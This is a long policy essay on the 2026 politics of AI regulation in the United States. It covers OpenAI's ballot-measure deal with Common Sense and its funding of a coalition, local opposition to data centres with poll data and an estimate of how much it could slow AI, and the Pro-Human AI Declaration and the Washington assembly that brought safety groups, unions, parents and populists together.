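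On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, undergo independent audits and stop their chatbots from fostering emotional dependence in children. CalMatters (2026) reported that, in return, Common Sense dropped its proposed bans on phones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that it also dropped families' right to sue, leaving enforcement to the state's attorney general.

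Common Sense had good reasons to settle. Newsom had just vetoed its bill, and a contest between two similar ballot measures could have been expensive and confused voters. In 2020, companies such as Uber and DoorDash spent $200 million to win a California ballot measure on gig work. Common Sense's founder, Jim Steyer, said he would pursue "every avenue, from the legislature to the ballot".

Common Sense's allies were angry about both the terms and the way it had reached them. John Bennett, who runs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, complained that it had negotiated without groups that had lobbied alongside it. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes two further objections, that the measure defined "severe harms" so narrowly that companies might escape responsibility for emotional distress, and that legislators would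 have needed a two-thirds vote to change it. In March a coalition that included the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules" and asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure (EPIC, 2026).

OpenAI and Common Sense put the measure on hold, and legislators used its framework as a starting point for Adam's Law. Families regained a right to sue over several kinds of violation. OpenAI (2026) supported the new law and said in a letter to Newsom that it built partly on the company's own work on the ballot measure.

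This outcome suggests that the other groups were right to hold out. But the ballot measure may have made it harder for OpenAI to oppose a law with many of the same ideas, so Common Sense can claim some credit. Common Sense still backed Adam's Law after the deal, and has since criticised ChatGPT for Teens.

The episode shows why separate settlements are tempting. Common Sense could give up the right to sue and still win age checks and audits for children, while the families who might have used that right took no part in the negotiation. Safety advocates had even less at stake in it. Around the same time, other campaigners proposed a ballot initiative for a state commission that could slow or stop AI development if it suspected a catastrophic risk. OpenAI could satisfy Common Sense without discussing such a commission.

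### Who paid for the coalition?

OpenAI also funded the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. Organisers at several children's charities told the San Francisco Standard that they had joined without knowing about the funding. One leader described "a very grimy feeling" on finding out, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. At least two organisations withdrew. Futurism's *Open Secrets* calls the coalition a front group founded by lawyers working for OpenAI.

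A January filing with the state, OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), disclosed the funding by listing the coalition as "sponsored by OpenAI". But a small charity that receives a friendly invitation is unlikely to search campaign-finance records first, and the organisers should have told it who was paying. The reports concern one company and one coalition, so they don't show that AI companies fund the child-welfare movement as a whole.

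Other ties to AI companies are public. The Family Online Safety Institute, which brings companies and charities together, announced OpenAI as a member in *The Family Online Safety Institute Welcomes OpenAI as Newest Member*. Fairplay has avoided such ties, and its director dismissed OpenAI's April proposals on child safety as "half-measures" in *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026).

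Amba Kak, co-director of the research group AI Now, thinks public fear of AI has made it impossible for companies to oppose every rule. She says in AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Go on Charm Offensive to Avert Public Backlash* that their next best move is to put themselves "in the driver's seat". Children's safety is an attractive place to start because a company can accept strict rules for teenagers and keep selling to adults and businesses much as before. Child-welfare groups take company money, but so do others, as the AFT's training academy shows. Allies would learn more by asking whether a group still supports demands that would hurt its donor, such as a right to sue, than by asking whether it takes company money.

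### What an exemption for children would do

Federal preemption creates the same temptation at the national level. President Trump's December 2025 order called for a national law that would override state AI laws but exempt those on child safety. Under such a law, California could probably still enforce Adam's Law, but it could lose rules on automated firing, biased hiring software or catastrophic risk because they are not child-safety laws.

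An exemption for child-safety laws would give a child-welfare group much of what it wanted, and any further lobbying would be to protect other groups' laws. If it stopped lobbying, the other movements would lose their most persuasive witnesses. Adam's Law passed the California Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. A legislator who would hesitate to vote against bereaved parents may find it much easier to vote against a union or a think tank. Demand Progress, a left-leaning campaign group, has already cited companies' failures to protect children as a reason not to block state AI laws. An exemption would make that argument much weaker.

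Child-welfare groups also have self-interested reasons to refuse the bargain. Companies could argue in court about where child safety ends, especially since Adam's Law also protects adults when a company doesn't check ages. The states' lawsuits against OpenAI rest on general consumer law, which an exemption for children might not fully protect. A law that covered only children would also stop protecting teenagers when they turn 18. It would not have covered the 23-year-old Texan on the committee's list of deaths linked to chatbots, who spent his last four hours talking to ChatGPT.

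## Is local opposition to data centres part of the same cause?

A town that blocks a data centre may not help anyone else who worries about AI, because the developer may build it in the next county. Residents who want quiet nights and cheap electricity would still count that as a victory, but safety advocates would gain nothing, since the same computers could train the same models there. The two groups share a cause only if residents also object to AI itself, or if their campaigns reduce total computing power instead of moving it elsewhere.

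### How a dispute runs

A developer usually begins by buying land or an option on it, often without telling the neighbours which company will use the site. Much of this land is farmland, so the council has to rezone it for industry. The developer also needs contracts for electricity and water. Many residents first hear of the project around the time of the rezoning hearing. If the council approves the project, residents can sue, campaign against the councillors or collect signatures for a ballot measure.

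In September 2025 the council of Harwood, a small city in North Dakota, rezoned 320 acres of farmland so that Applied Digital, a Texas company, could build a data centre costing billions of dollars. Residents complained about noise, water, air quality, electricity bills, traffic and the loss of the city's small-town character, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). Mike Swartz, who campaigned for tighter rules, said the speed of the project had "blindsided" people. The dispute went to a vote fourteen months after the rezoning.

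The campaigners proposed an amendment to the city's charter that would have required the city, before approving another large project, to get an independent review of the technical information, publish more of it, hold a public hearing and justify its decision in writing. On 3 November 2026 voters rejected the amendment by 325 to 105. Its supporters put much of the blame on the campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). The mayor, Blake Hankey, said the requirements would have been a financial burden on such a small city and could have affected other businesses. The amendment covered large developments of any kind and would not have affected Applied Digital's project, which was already going ahead, although headline writers called the result a vote in favour of data centres.

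Opponents elsewhere have had more success with utilities. In Michigan, a restriction on water service is blocking a data centre being developed by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to Fortune (2026). A win for residents may not be final, though, because data-centre operators and landowners often sue in response (Clark and Halsey, *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, 2026).

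### What residents object to

In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centres to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources that data centres use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned the quality of local life, such as traffic or a better use for the land, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher electricity bills. Pollution, including noise, was named by 16%.

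Fewer people mentioned AI itself. Andy Masley, a blogger who defends data centres against environmental criticism but worries about advanced AI, estimates the share at 14% to 27%. He gives a range because Gallup did not say how much two of its categories overlapped.

Democrats and Republicans give similar reasons for opposing data centres. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a University of Virginia survey of more than 3,200 adults, found that "water" and "power" were the most common words among opponents in both parties. Democrats mentioned the environment much more often than Republicans did. They also oppose data centres more strongly and react more when a question mentions AI.

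That last difference comes from *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), an August poll of 2,007 adults by ITIF, a think tank that wants more data centres. Among all adults, 42% supported building data centres in America for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, but only 31% supported building them for training AI models.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey gives more reason to separate the two issues. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country stayed at about 40%. People who used AI almost every day were much more hopeful about it than people who never used it, but they were nearly as likely to oppose a data centre.

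| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose an AI data centre in their area (Gallup, March) | 56% | 39% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July) | 69% | 54% |
| Oppose building more for banking, streaming and photos (ITIF, August) | 27% | 19% |
| Oppose building more for training AI (ITIF, August) | 41% | 24% |

Masley concludes that people are mostly angry about the buildings and what they have heard the buildings do, though he admits that this conclusion is convenient for him. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues nearly the opposite, that people distrust AI, technology companies, big money and construction in general, and then pick up whatever complaint is available. An experiment at the University of Virginia supports this view. Researchers compared reactions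 to data centres, warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills, and concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three but treat a data centre as a chance to judge the AI industry, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026).

Both explanations can be partly right. Although a steady dislike of AI can't by itself explain why opposition jumped in four months, it can explain why people readily believe bad news about data centres and doubt developers' promises. Most opponents know the buildings only by reputation. Only 8% live near one (Bove, *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, 2026), and the Pew Research Center found that living near one makes little difference to people's views (Axios, *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*, 2026).

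Neither explanation implies that these people are safety advocates. Even the LessWrong author, who worries about existential risk, thinks this worry has played only a small part in the opposition so far. The opposition also seems, for now, to be peculiar to the United States. Slides from Public First, the polling company that worked with ITIF, call it "uniquely American" (*The opposition to data centers*, 2026), although there were earlier disputes elsewhere, such as the one in Zeewolde.

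### From town halls to Congress

Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* reports that at least 25 American data-centre projects were cancelled in 2025 and nearly 100 met some opposition. By August 2026 more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centres, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). In October the National Security Institute estimated that public opposition had blocked or stalled projects worth more than $100 billion. That figure overstates what opponents have prevented, because developers may still build some of the stalled projects.

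Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide moratorium on data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The state may try again, since its incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause while the state wrote regulations. By late September she had not signed a somewhat stronger bill that legislators had passed, according to *Fight to stop data centers unites Americans* (Kolhatkar, 2026).

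Voters then went against the industry in 40 of the 41 local measures that the election website Ballotpedia tracked in ten states on 3 November, with Harwood the only exception. The successful measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Two in Illinois only expressed opposition, while others set zoning rules or required a public vote on projects above a certain size. Ohio had almost twenty of the measures, and ten cities and villages there restricted large data centres in their charters, several with more than 70% of the vote, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

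These results show how unpopular data centres are, but they are weak evidence of how much computing power the voters stopped. Some measures were precautions in places where no project had been proposed. Campaigners also tend to put questions on the ballot where they expect to win. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over electricity costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers have been fighting over these issues for years. Their campaigns began with power stations and factories, and ideas about AI have had little influence on them.

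Senator Sanders's proposal for a national moratorium connects the local fights to the safety advocates' concerns. When he announced it in March 2026, he spoke about jobs, children and war, and warned that "human beings could actually lose control over the planet" (*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*). Other supporters have different aims. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) calls a moratorium the only leverage that could force democratic control of AI. Under the model terms in AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, the ban would last until public protections were in place, and states and towns could make stricter rules. Kolhatkar, who supports a national ban, concedes that gridlock in Congress and President Trump's backing for AI companies are obstacles.

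### How much could this slow AI?

The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to an October 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. If opponents blocked half of all new capacity, the industry would need one extra doubling to reach any given level, so it would get there nine months late. For any other share *s*, the delay in months is:

9 × log₂(1 / (1 − *s*))

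| Share of new capacity blocked | Delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months |
| 25% | 3.7 months |
| 50% | 9 months |
| 60% | 12 months |
| 84% | 24 months |

The delay does not build up over time. If opponents blocked a quarter of new capacity every year for a decade, the industry would still be only 3.7 months behind at the end. To gain the extra year or two of safety research that Amodei hopes for, opponents would have to block between 60% and 84% of the world's new capacity.

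The calculation assumes that growth otherwise continues at the same rate and that no blocked project moves elsewhere. It also counts capacity worldwide, so blocking a tenth of American projects would cause a shorter delay than the first row shows. If the United States were due to host half of the world's new capacity, blocking a tenth of its projects would remove 5% of the total and cause a delay of about 20 days. If half of the blocked projects moved abroad, the delay would fall to about 10 days.

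Data centre projects do move when one place restricts them. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, but construction in the region continued, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have since committed billions to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. Singapore is a small island with neighbours willing to host data centres, so leaving the United States may be harder than this example suggests. Moving from one American county to another is much easier than leaving the country.

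Other obstacles also reduce the effect of local campaigns. In February 2026 Clark and Halsey judged that ageing power grids and slow grid connections threatened construction far more than residents did. If electricity is the main limit, some blocked projects would have been late anyway, and cancelling one may free up power for another.

Arvind Narayanan's estimate is much lower. According to Masley, he reckons that if a state banned data centres for a year and none of the blocked projects moved elsewhere, AI progress would be delayed by about five to ten hours. By the formula above, a ten-hour delay corresponds to blocking about a thousandth of the world's new capacity. That seems too little for a state such as Texas or Virginia, unless Narayanan thinks computing power accounts for only a small part of AI progress. But even a delay a hundred times longer would be about six weeks.

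A ban also affects some uses of AI more than others. Masley says companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen large campuses, and that he knows of no local campaign that has blocked one. If that is right, the campaigns mostly make AI slower and more expensive for its users, rather than hindering the development of dangerous abilities. Using AI and developing it are less distinct than they used to be, because companies now use AI to do AI research, which also needs computers. But a company short of capacity could still put its own research first and make its customers wait.

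### Why safety advocates disagree about the campaigns

Some safety advocates still welcome the campaigns. Data centres are enormous and use a great deal of electricity, so a government can check whether a company or a rival country is obeying a ban on building them. Checking what someone is doing with software is much harder. A ban is also easy to explain. In the forum discussion *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, one participant argues that people have rallied against data centres because that is where they have the most power. Residents may be able to vote on whether a data centre is built, but not on how OpenAI trains its next model.

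Advocates who oppose the campaigns worry about where the computers would go instead. The LessWrong post on public opinion argues that America's reluctance to host chips has already helped to justify sending huge numbers of them to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where the United States has less legal control over their use. Masley adds that pressure to divide computing among smaller sites would make it harder to see where companies are training their most powerful models. He thinks a national moratorium combined with strict export controls might be good policy, however.

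Another objection is that the campaigns could reduce public demand for other AI regulation. Masley fears that a politician who bans data centres will get credit for being tough on AI, and that when the next politician proposes rules for advanced models, voters will think the job is done. This reverses the distraction argument, since here safety advocates fear that a more popular cause will crowd out their own. The Annenberg survey offers some evidence against Masley's concern. While opposition to data centres rose by 12 points, the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI held steady at about two-thirds. However, the survey did not measure legislators' attention.

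Advocates also worry about being associated with other opponents of data centres. The post on Sanders's proposal warns that opponents of regulation would dismiss later safety bills as left-wing environmentalism. This risk is smaller than it was in March, because majorities of Republicans now oppose local data centres. Masley's complaint about accuracy is harder to answer. He cites a widely repeated claim that data centres raised household electricity bills by 267%. The figure was actually for the wholesale price at one point on the grid, near a New York nuclear plant that had recently closed. Repeating false claims like this would make it harder for safety advocates to convince people of their own startling claims about the future.

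### When the developer offers better terms

Many opponents say they would accept a local data centre if they were paid enough. The University of Virginia researchers asked people who did not support one how large a one-off tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% wanted more than $1 million. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is a lot for a county, but only 1.5% of the cost of the $16 billion data centre that Related Digital is developing in Saline, Michigan, for Oracle and OpenAI. About half of those who did not support a data centre would still want more, and some who named a price might reconsider when they saw the plans.

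Other terms might help too. A poll for the climate group America Is All In found people more willing to accept data centres that run on clean energy (Global Strategy Group's *New Poll Results* (2026)). Developers could fix electricity prices, reduce noise and compensate homeowners if their property lost value. But the writer Jasmine Sun, whom the LessWrong post quotes, found that residents often reject such promises outright. When she mentioned water-saving cooling systems, tax payments or a thousand new jobs, they told her they didn't believe the companies.

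An alliance could help residents with this problem. A national group can pay for lawyers and engineers to check a developer's claims, and put residents in touch with people in towns where developers have already made the same promises. Campaigns in neighbouring counties can also agree on minimum terms, so that a developer can't play one county off against another. Construction unions will often side with the developer, but they also want it to keep its promises.

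Residents would lose out if their allies expected them to refuse every offer. Making a data centre quiet and clean-powered doesn't address a safety advocate's concerns if it trains the same dangerous model. Yet one town's refusal would achieve very little for safety. Blocking even a site with 1% of the world's new capacity would set growth back by about four days at most, and only if nobody built a replacement. It would be hard to ask a poor county to give up millions of dollars for that. The case for refusing is stronger in a campaign for a national ban, where each refusal adds to political pressure, but the town would still be giving up the money for a benefit shared by everyone.

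Residents and safety advocates could more easily agree to demand information. Before approving a site, a council could require the developer to disclose who will use it, how much power and water it will need, and whether advanced models will be trained there. Residents need most of these facts to judge an offer, and safety advocates need them to know where the most powerful systems are. Harwood's amendment would have made some of this information public. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a moratorium works only if officials use the time to gather data and make projects more transparent. A disclosure rule would also still be useful to both groups if the town later accepted the developer's offer.

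## What have the groups agreed on together?

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked safety advocates, union staff, bereaved parents, clergy and right-wing populists to agree on a list of demands. Their text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), contains 33 principles. It is the closest these movements have come to a set of demands that groups with different motives all support in public. According to its website, 908 people and 313 organisations have signed it.

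### The meeting in New Orleans

About 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans from 26 to 28 January. None of them knew who else was coming until they arrived, according to Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The biographies on the meeting's web page, Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), show that the organisers drew from a wide range of groups. Two people came from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and others came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the union federation's technology arm. Megan Garcia also attended, as did the technology editor of Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme and the founder of PauseAI's American branch.

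The institute's Emilia Javorsky said the organisers deliberately left out AI executives such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk, according to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*. This was a change from the institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) points out that Musk was among that letter's more than 30,000 signatories and then founded his own AI company. Researchers who study AI's present harms had also attacked the letter for ignoring those harms. Inviting unions and parents was a reasonable response to both problems. But the signatories have since come to include an industry executive, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

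Accounts differ on who wrote the text. Bracy, who attended, says the participants created it together over two days. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, describes several workshops and a final meeting to ratify the result. In *Keep the Future Human*, written for the G20 Interfaith Forum, Richardson says the declaration appeared at the end, after the discussions. All three accounts could be true if the institute brought a draft and the participants amended it. Ninety people who had mostly never met would have struggled to write 33 principles from scratch in two days.

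Richardson describes discussions about wealth and power, human dignity, and freedom and privacy, which match the second, third and fourth parts of the declaration. The first part, on keeping humans in charge, is closer to the opening talk by Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, who warned of a "race to replace" people. The institute may therefore have supplied the safety demands and its guests much of the rest, though one participant's summary is weak evidence for that.

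Bracy arrived aggrieved because she thinks AI safety groups criticise the left more harshly than anyone else. She had never met 97% of the people in the room. She runs a large coalition herself, yet she hadn't known that their organisations existed and wondered afterwards why, which shows how little these movements had mixed. A mother whose child had died after an encounter with a chatbot moved her to tears. Bracy thinks the declaration is too incoherent to work as a political statement, but she considers it a foundation for a movement and wants the left to champion it.

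### Whose concerns are in the five parts?

Nobody has published a record of who proposed each clause, but most are easy to match with a movement.

**Keeping humans in charge** is mostly the safety advocates' agenda. Powerful systems would need an off-switch, and companies could not design AI to copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Independent reviewers would examine highly autonomous systems before anyone developed them. That is earlier than most testing laws require, and it would cover experimental models like the one behind the Hugging Face incident. Companies would also have to describe their systems' capabilities and limitations honestly. This suits people on both sides of the argument about AI's abilities, because it would stop companies from exaggerating to investors as well as from hiding dangers from regulators.

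**Avoiding concentration of power** draws on the complaints of AI populists and the left. It opposes monopolies and government bailouts, and calls for AI's benefits to be "shared broadly". The clause on bailouts would matter most to people who expect the AI bubble to burst. Another clause, against letting AI "irreversibly limit our agency over our future", comes close to defining existential risk without using the term.

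**Protecting the human experience** combines the demands of child-welfare groups with religious leaders' worries about family and community. Companies would have to label AI-generated content that people might mistake for human work, and chatbots could not pose as humans or professionals.

**Human agency and liberty** covers privacy, free speech and religious practice. The signatories want people to be able to have their personal data deleted from training sets, and they reject legal personhood for AI. Richardson reports that participants worried about courts treating a chatbot's output as protected speech, the defence that Character.AI tried against Garcia. The clause on personhood also asks companies not to build AI that would *deserve* it. It is odd for a capability sceptic to sign this, because the request only makes sense if such AI could be built.

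The movements' interests overlap most on **responsibility and accountability**. Developers would be liable for defects and inadequate safety controls. Executives could face criminal penalties if they were responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that caused catastrophic harm, so the same provision gives both parents and safety advocates their toughest sanction. AI that does the work of a doctor, lawyer or therapist would have to meet the same professional duties, including disclosure of conflicts of interest, which might help nurses who distrust their hospitals' software.

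### The wording on superintelligence

The declaration would ban work on superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for it. The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets essentially the same conditions. It has far more signatories, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the British actor Stephen Fry, but the ban is its only demand.

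The conditions make it easier for people with different hopes to sign. Those who never want superintelligence can sign expecting that the conditions will never be met, and those who want it eventually can sign expecting that they will be. People who think nobody can build superintelligence lose little by supporting a ban on it. Some of them may still refuse, because supporting a ban implies that the companies' ambitions are realistic. Scherer's objection to politicians who accept the industry's premise would also apply here.

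A legislator would have to decide what counts as superintelligence, whether scientists employed by AI companies count towards the consensus, and how to measure public support, because the signatories left these questions open. A developer also can't know in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence, so an enforceable ban would have to apply well before that point. The clause on self-improvement is closer to what companies do today, since AI already performs part of the research at Anthropic under human direction. Whether that is "autonomous" self-improvement depends on how much direction the humans give, and a company could keep someone nominally in charge to stay within the rule.

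### Vague on work, precise on children

The preamble warns that AI will replace people in most jobs, but the principles give workers little they could use. They call for shared prosperity and for "democratic support" before AI transforms work, which could mean a ballot of the workforce, an act of Congress or a favourable opinion poll. None of the 33 clauses mentions notice, retraining or a right of appeal for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Richardson says participants in New Orleans talked about strengthening unions as a counterweight to the companies, but the declaration doesn't mention unions or collective bargaining.

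It is much more specific about children. Companies would not be allowed to exploit them through emotional attachment, and chatbots would be tested before release, as drugs are, for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts and worsening mental disorders. California's Adam's Law, passed later in the year, has similar provisions.

The presence of bereaved parents probably helps explain the difference. Hardly anyone in these movements would also defend a chatbot that manipulates children, whereas a demand for collective bargaining might have driven away conservatives. The Heritage Foundation, for example, has long supported "right-to-work" laws, which unions regard as an attack on their funding.

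Several other causes are missing:

- **Data centres:** there is nothing about where companies may build them, or about their electricity and water. A clause against construction would have put the AFL-CIO's technology arm in conflict with the building trades.
- **Discrimination:** no clause deals with AI that treats people worse because of race, sex or disability, which is a central concern of AI ethics.
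- **Surveillance at work:** the general rules on personal data might help, but none is about employers.
- **State laws:** the signatories take no position on federal preemption.

Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition by an international campaign group, restores two of these complaints. It asks people to support the declaration because AI is spying on them and raising their energy bills, and it blames billionaires such as Musk and Altman. The campaigners evidently thought the original text needed additions to appeal to a left-leaning public.

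### Who signed, and who did not

Signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute circulated, agree only "with the spirit" of its principles, so signing commits an organisation to less than the list of demands suggests. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute repeated that phrase in its own statement, then added the federation's eight principles, which include collective bargaining. It also urged people to recognise AI's limitations and not to treat its adoption as inevitable. Project Liberty Institute, which promotes user control of data, signed with a note that the provisions on liability and competition needed more work.

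The Future of Life Institute published the declaration with a list of signatories and an opinion poll, *New Poll* (2026). In April the list included three labour organisations: the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the AFT and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. It did not include the AFL-CIO itself, the Teamsters, the car workers' union, the Communications Workers of America (CWA) or the Service Employees International Union (SEIU). Child-welfare groups were better represented, with Garcia's foundation, Parents RISE! and the Heat Initiative, though Common Sense Media and Fairplay were absent. European signatories included the French Center for AI Safety and PauseAI Spain, but not Britain's TUC.

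The big civil-rights groups were missing too, including the ACLU and the NAACP, the oldest national organisation for Black Americans' rights. Three of the best-known institutes that study AI's present harms did not sign either: AI Now, Data & Society and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, did sign as an individual.

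None of the absent groups appears to have given a public reason, and some may never have been invited. The ACLU and EPIC had staff in New Orleans, so they knew about it. Either the silence on discrimination or a dislike of Bannon would be reason enough for a civil-rights organisation to stay away.

The total of 313 organisations is also a poor measure of the alliance's size. The April list includes organisations as different as the 1.8-million-member AFT, a travel website and a German research network on extraterrestrial intelligence, and some names appear twice.

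### A workers' letter with safety groups' signatures

In the spring of 2026, more than 40 organisations sent Congress a letter about AI at work. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, reproduces the letter in *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). It led the effort with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups. The organisations asked for federal protection against discrimination, surveillance and economic insecurity caused by employers' use of AI. They argued that national rules should be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further.

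Two groups that work on catastrophic risk, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, were among the original signatories. The Future of Life Institute added its name by 7 May, after the letter had gone to Congress. All three signed even though the letter does not mention superintelligence or loss of control.

Safety groups still gave up little by supporting the letter. It doesn't endorse a particular bill, and they have their own reason to defend state laws because they also want states to regulate frontier AI companies. The letter doesn't mention collective bargaining either, even though unions helped to write it.

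SEIU, CWA, the public-sector union AFSCME, Data & Society and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights all signed the letter, as did the AFL-CIO in its own name. These organisations were willing to appear beside safety groups once the subject was work and no prominent right-wing populists were involved. We can't tell which of these differences mattered more. Only seven of the letter's 42 eventual signatories were on the declaration's April list.

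| Demand | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Letter to Congress, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban superintelligence until conditions are met | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protect children from chatbots | No | Yes, in detail | No |
| Make AI companies liable for harm | No | Yes | No |
| Prevent discrimination | No | No | Yes |
| Limit surveillance at work | No | No | Yes |
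| Preserve states' power to regulate AI | No | No | Yes |
| Guarantee collective bargaining | No | No | No |
| Restrict data centres | No | No | No |

No demand appears in all three texts. The last two rows, on collective bargaining and data centres, make it harder to combine the texts into one programme, because collective bargaining is the unions' first request and data centres have caused the largest public backlash against the industry.

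The Future of Life Institute has done more than add its signature. Hardin describes its advertising campaign of up to $8 million, and in March it also began working with Florida's state agencies on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The Florida work meant that a safety organisation was spending staff time on the child-welfare groups' concerns.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

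On 15 September 2026 the institute brought the alliance to Washington for the all-day Pro-Human Assembly. Several hundred people attended, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Bannon were the main attractions. The speakers also included the AFL-CIO's Liz Shuler, the AFT's Randi Weingarten, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, Republican and Democratic members of Congress, and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco.

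Garcia made the most useful commitment. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes her as saying that "we don't trade lives" and that parents would not accept a good children's online safety law in exchange for a bad AI law. Federal preemption with an exemption for children would be roughly such a bargain. She can't bind other child-welfare groups, but they would find it hard to accept the deal while she publicly opposed it.

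*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that the speakers agreed AI needed stronger safeguards but disagreed about what these should be. The clearest split was over China. Sanders urged President Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He had recently announced a bill with the same aims, which, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), put him on the side of the "doomers". Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party and cut off China's supply of American chips before working on domestic rules.

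Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon were both answering the objection that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had given this as the reason Congress could not impose one that weekend, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026). Sanders's answer was to get China to stop as well, and Bannon's was to make it unable to catch up.

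In principle, a government could combine the two approaches by using chip controls as leverage in treaty negotiations. But a treaty needs inspections and some trust, and China has little reason to accept inspectors from a country that is trying to quarantine it. The declaration avoids this problem by leaving China out. Supporters of a national law to slow AI would soon have to address it, because Johnson's objection would come up in the first debate.

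They also disagreed about who should act. Bannon told the audience that Congress would take too long and that "this is going to have to be executive action". Sanders complained that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, but his treaty also depends on Trump, whose ignorance about AI he called "truly embarrassing". Trump had just dismissed the AI companies' own warnings as exaggerated. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a prominent Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, but this did not persuade the White House.

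A more permanent organisation, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, launched on the day of the assembly. Aguirre founded it with the businessman Frank McCourt and others. It plans to coordinate policy, test campaign messages, help countries other than the United States and China to work together, and build AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) describes the members as coming from technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and movement-building. It doesn't mention unions or churches, though some may belong. A coalition that includes investors and builds its own AI may be better funded than the alliance that met in New Orleans, but PauseAI's supporters would struggle to see parts of its programme as their own.

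### Should the left share a stage with Bannon?

The angriest criticism of the assembly came from the far left. In *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026), Joseph Kishore calls Bannon a fascist and accuses Sanders and the union leaders of making the far right respectable. One speaker, Amy Kremer, leads Humans First and organised the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Another, Senator Marsha Blackburn, has promised to deport immigrants "whether it takes planes, trains or starships". Kishore argues that the alliance will confuse people who are angry with Trump and lead them away from opposing him.

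He also attacks the host's funding. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it about $665 million in 2021. In 2022 the institute offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by a Swedish outlet that promotes antisemitic conspiracy theories. (The institute withdrew the offer before paying anything.)

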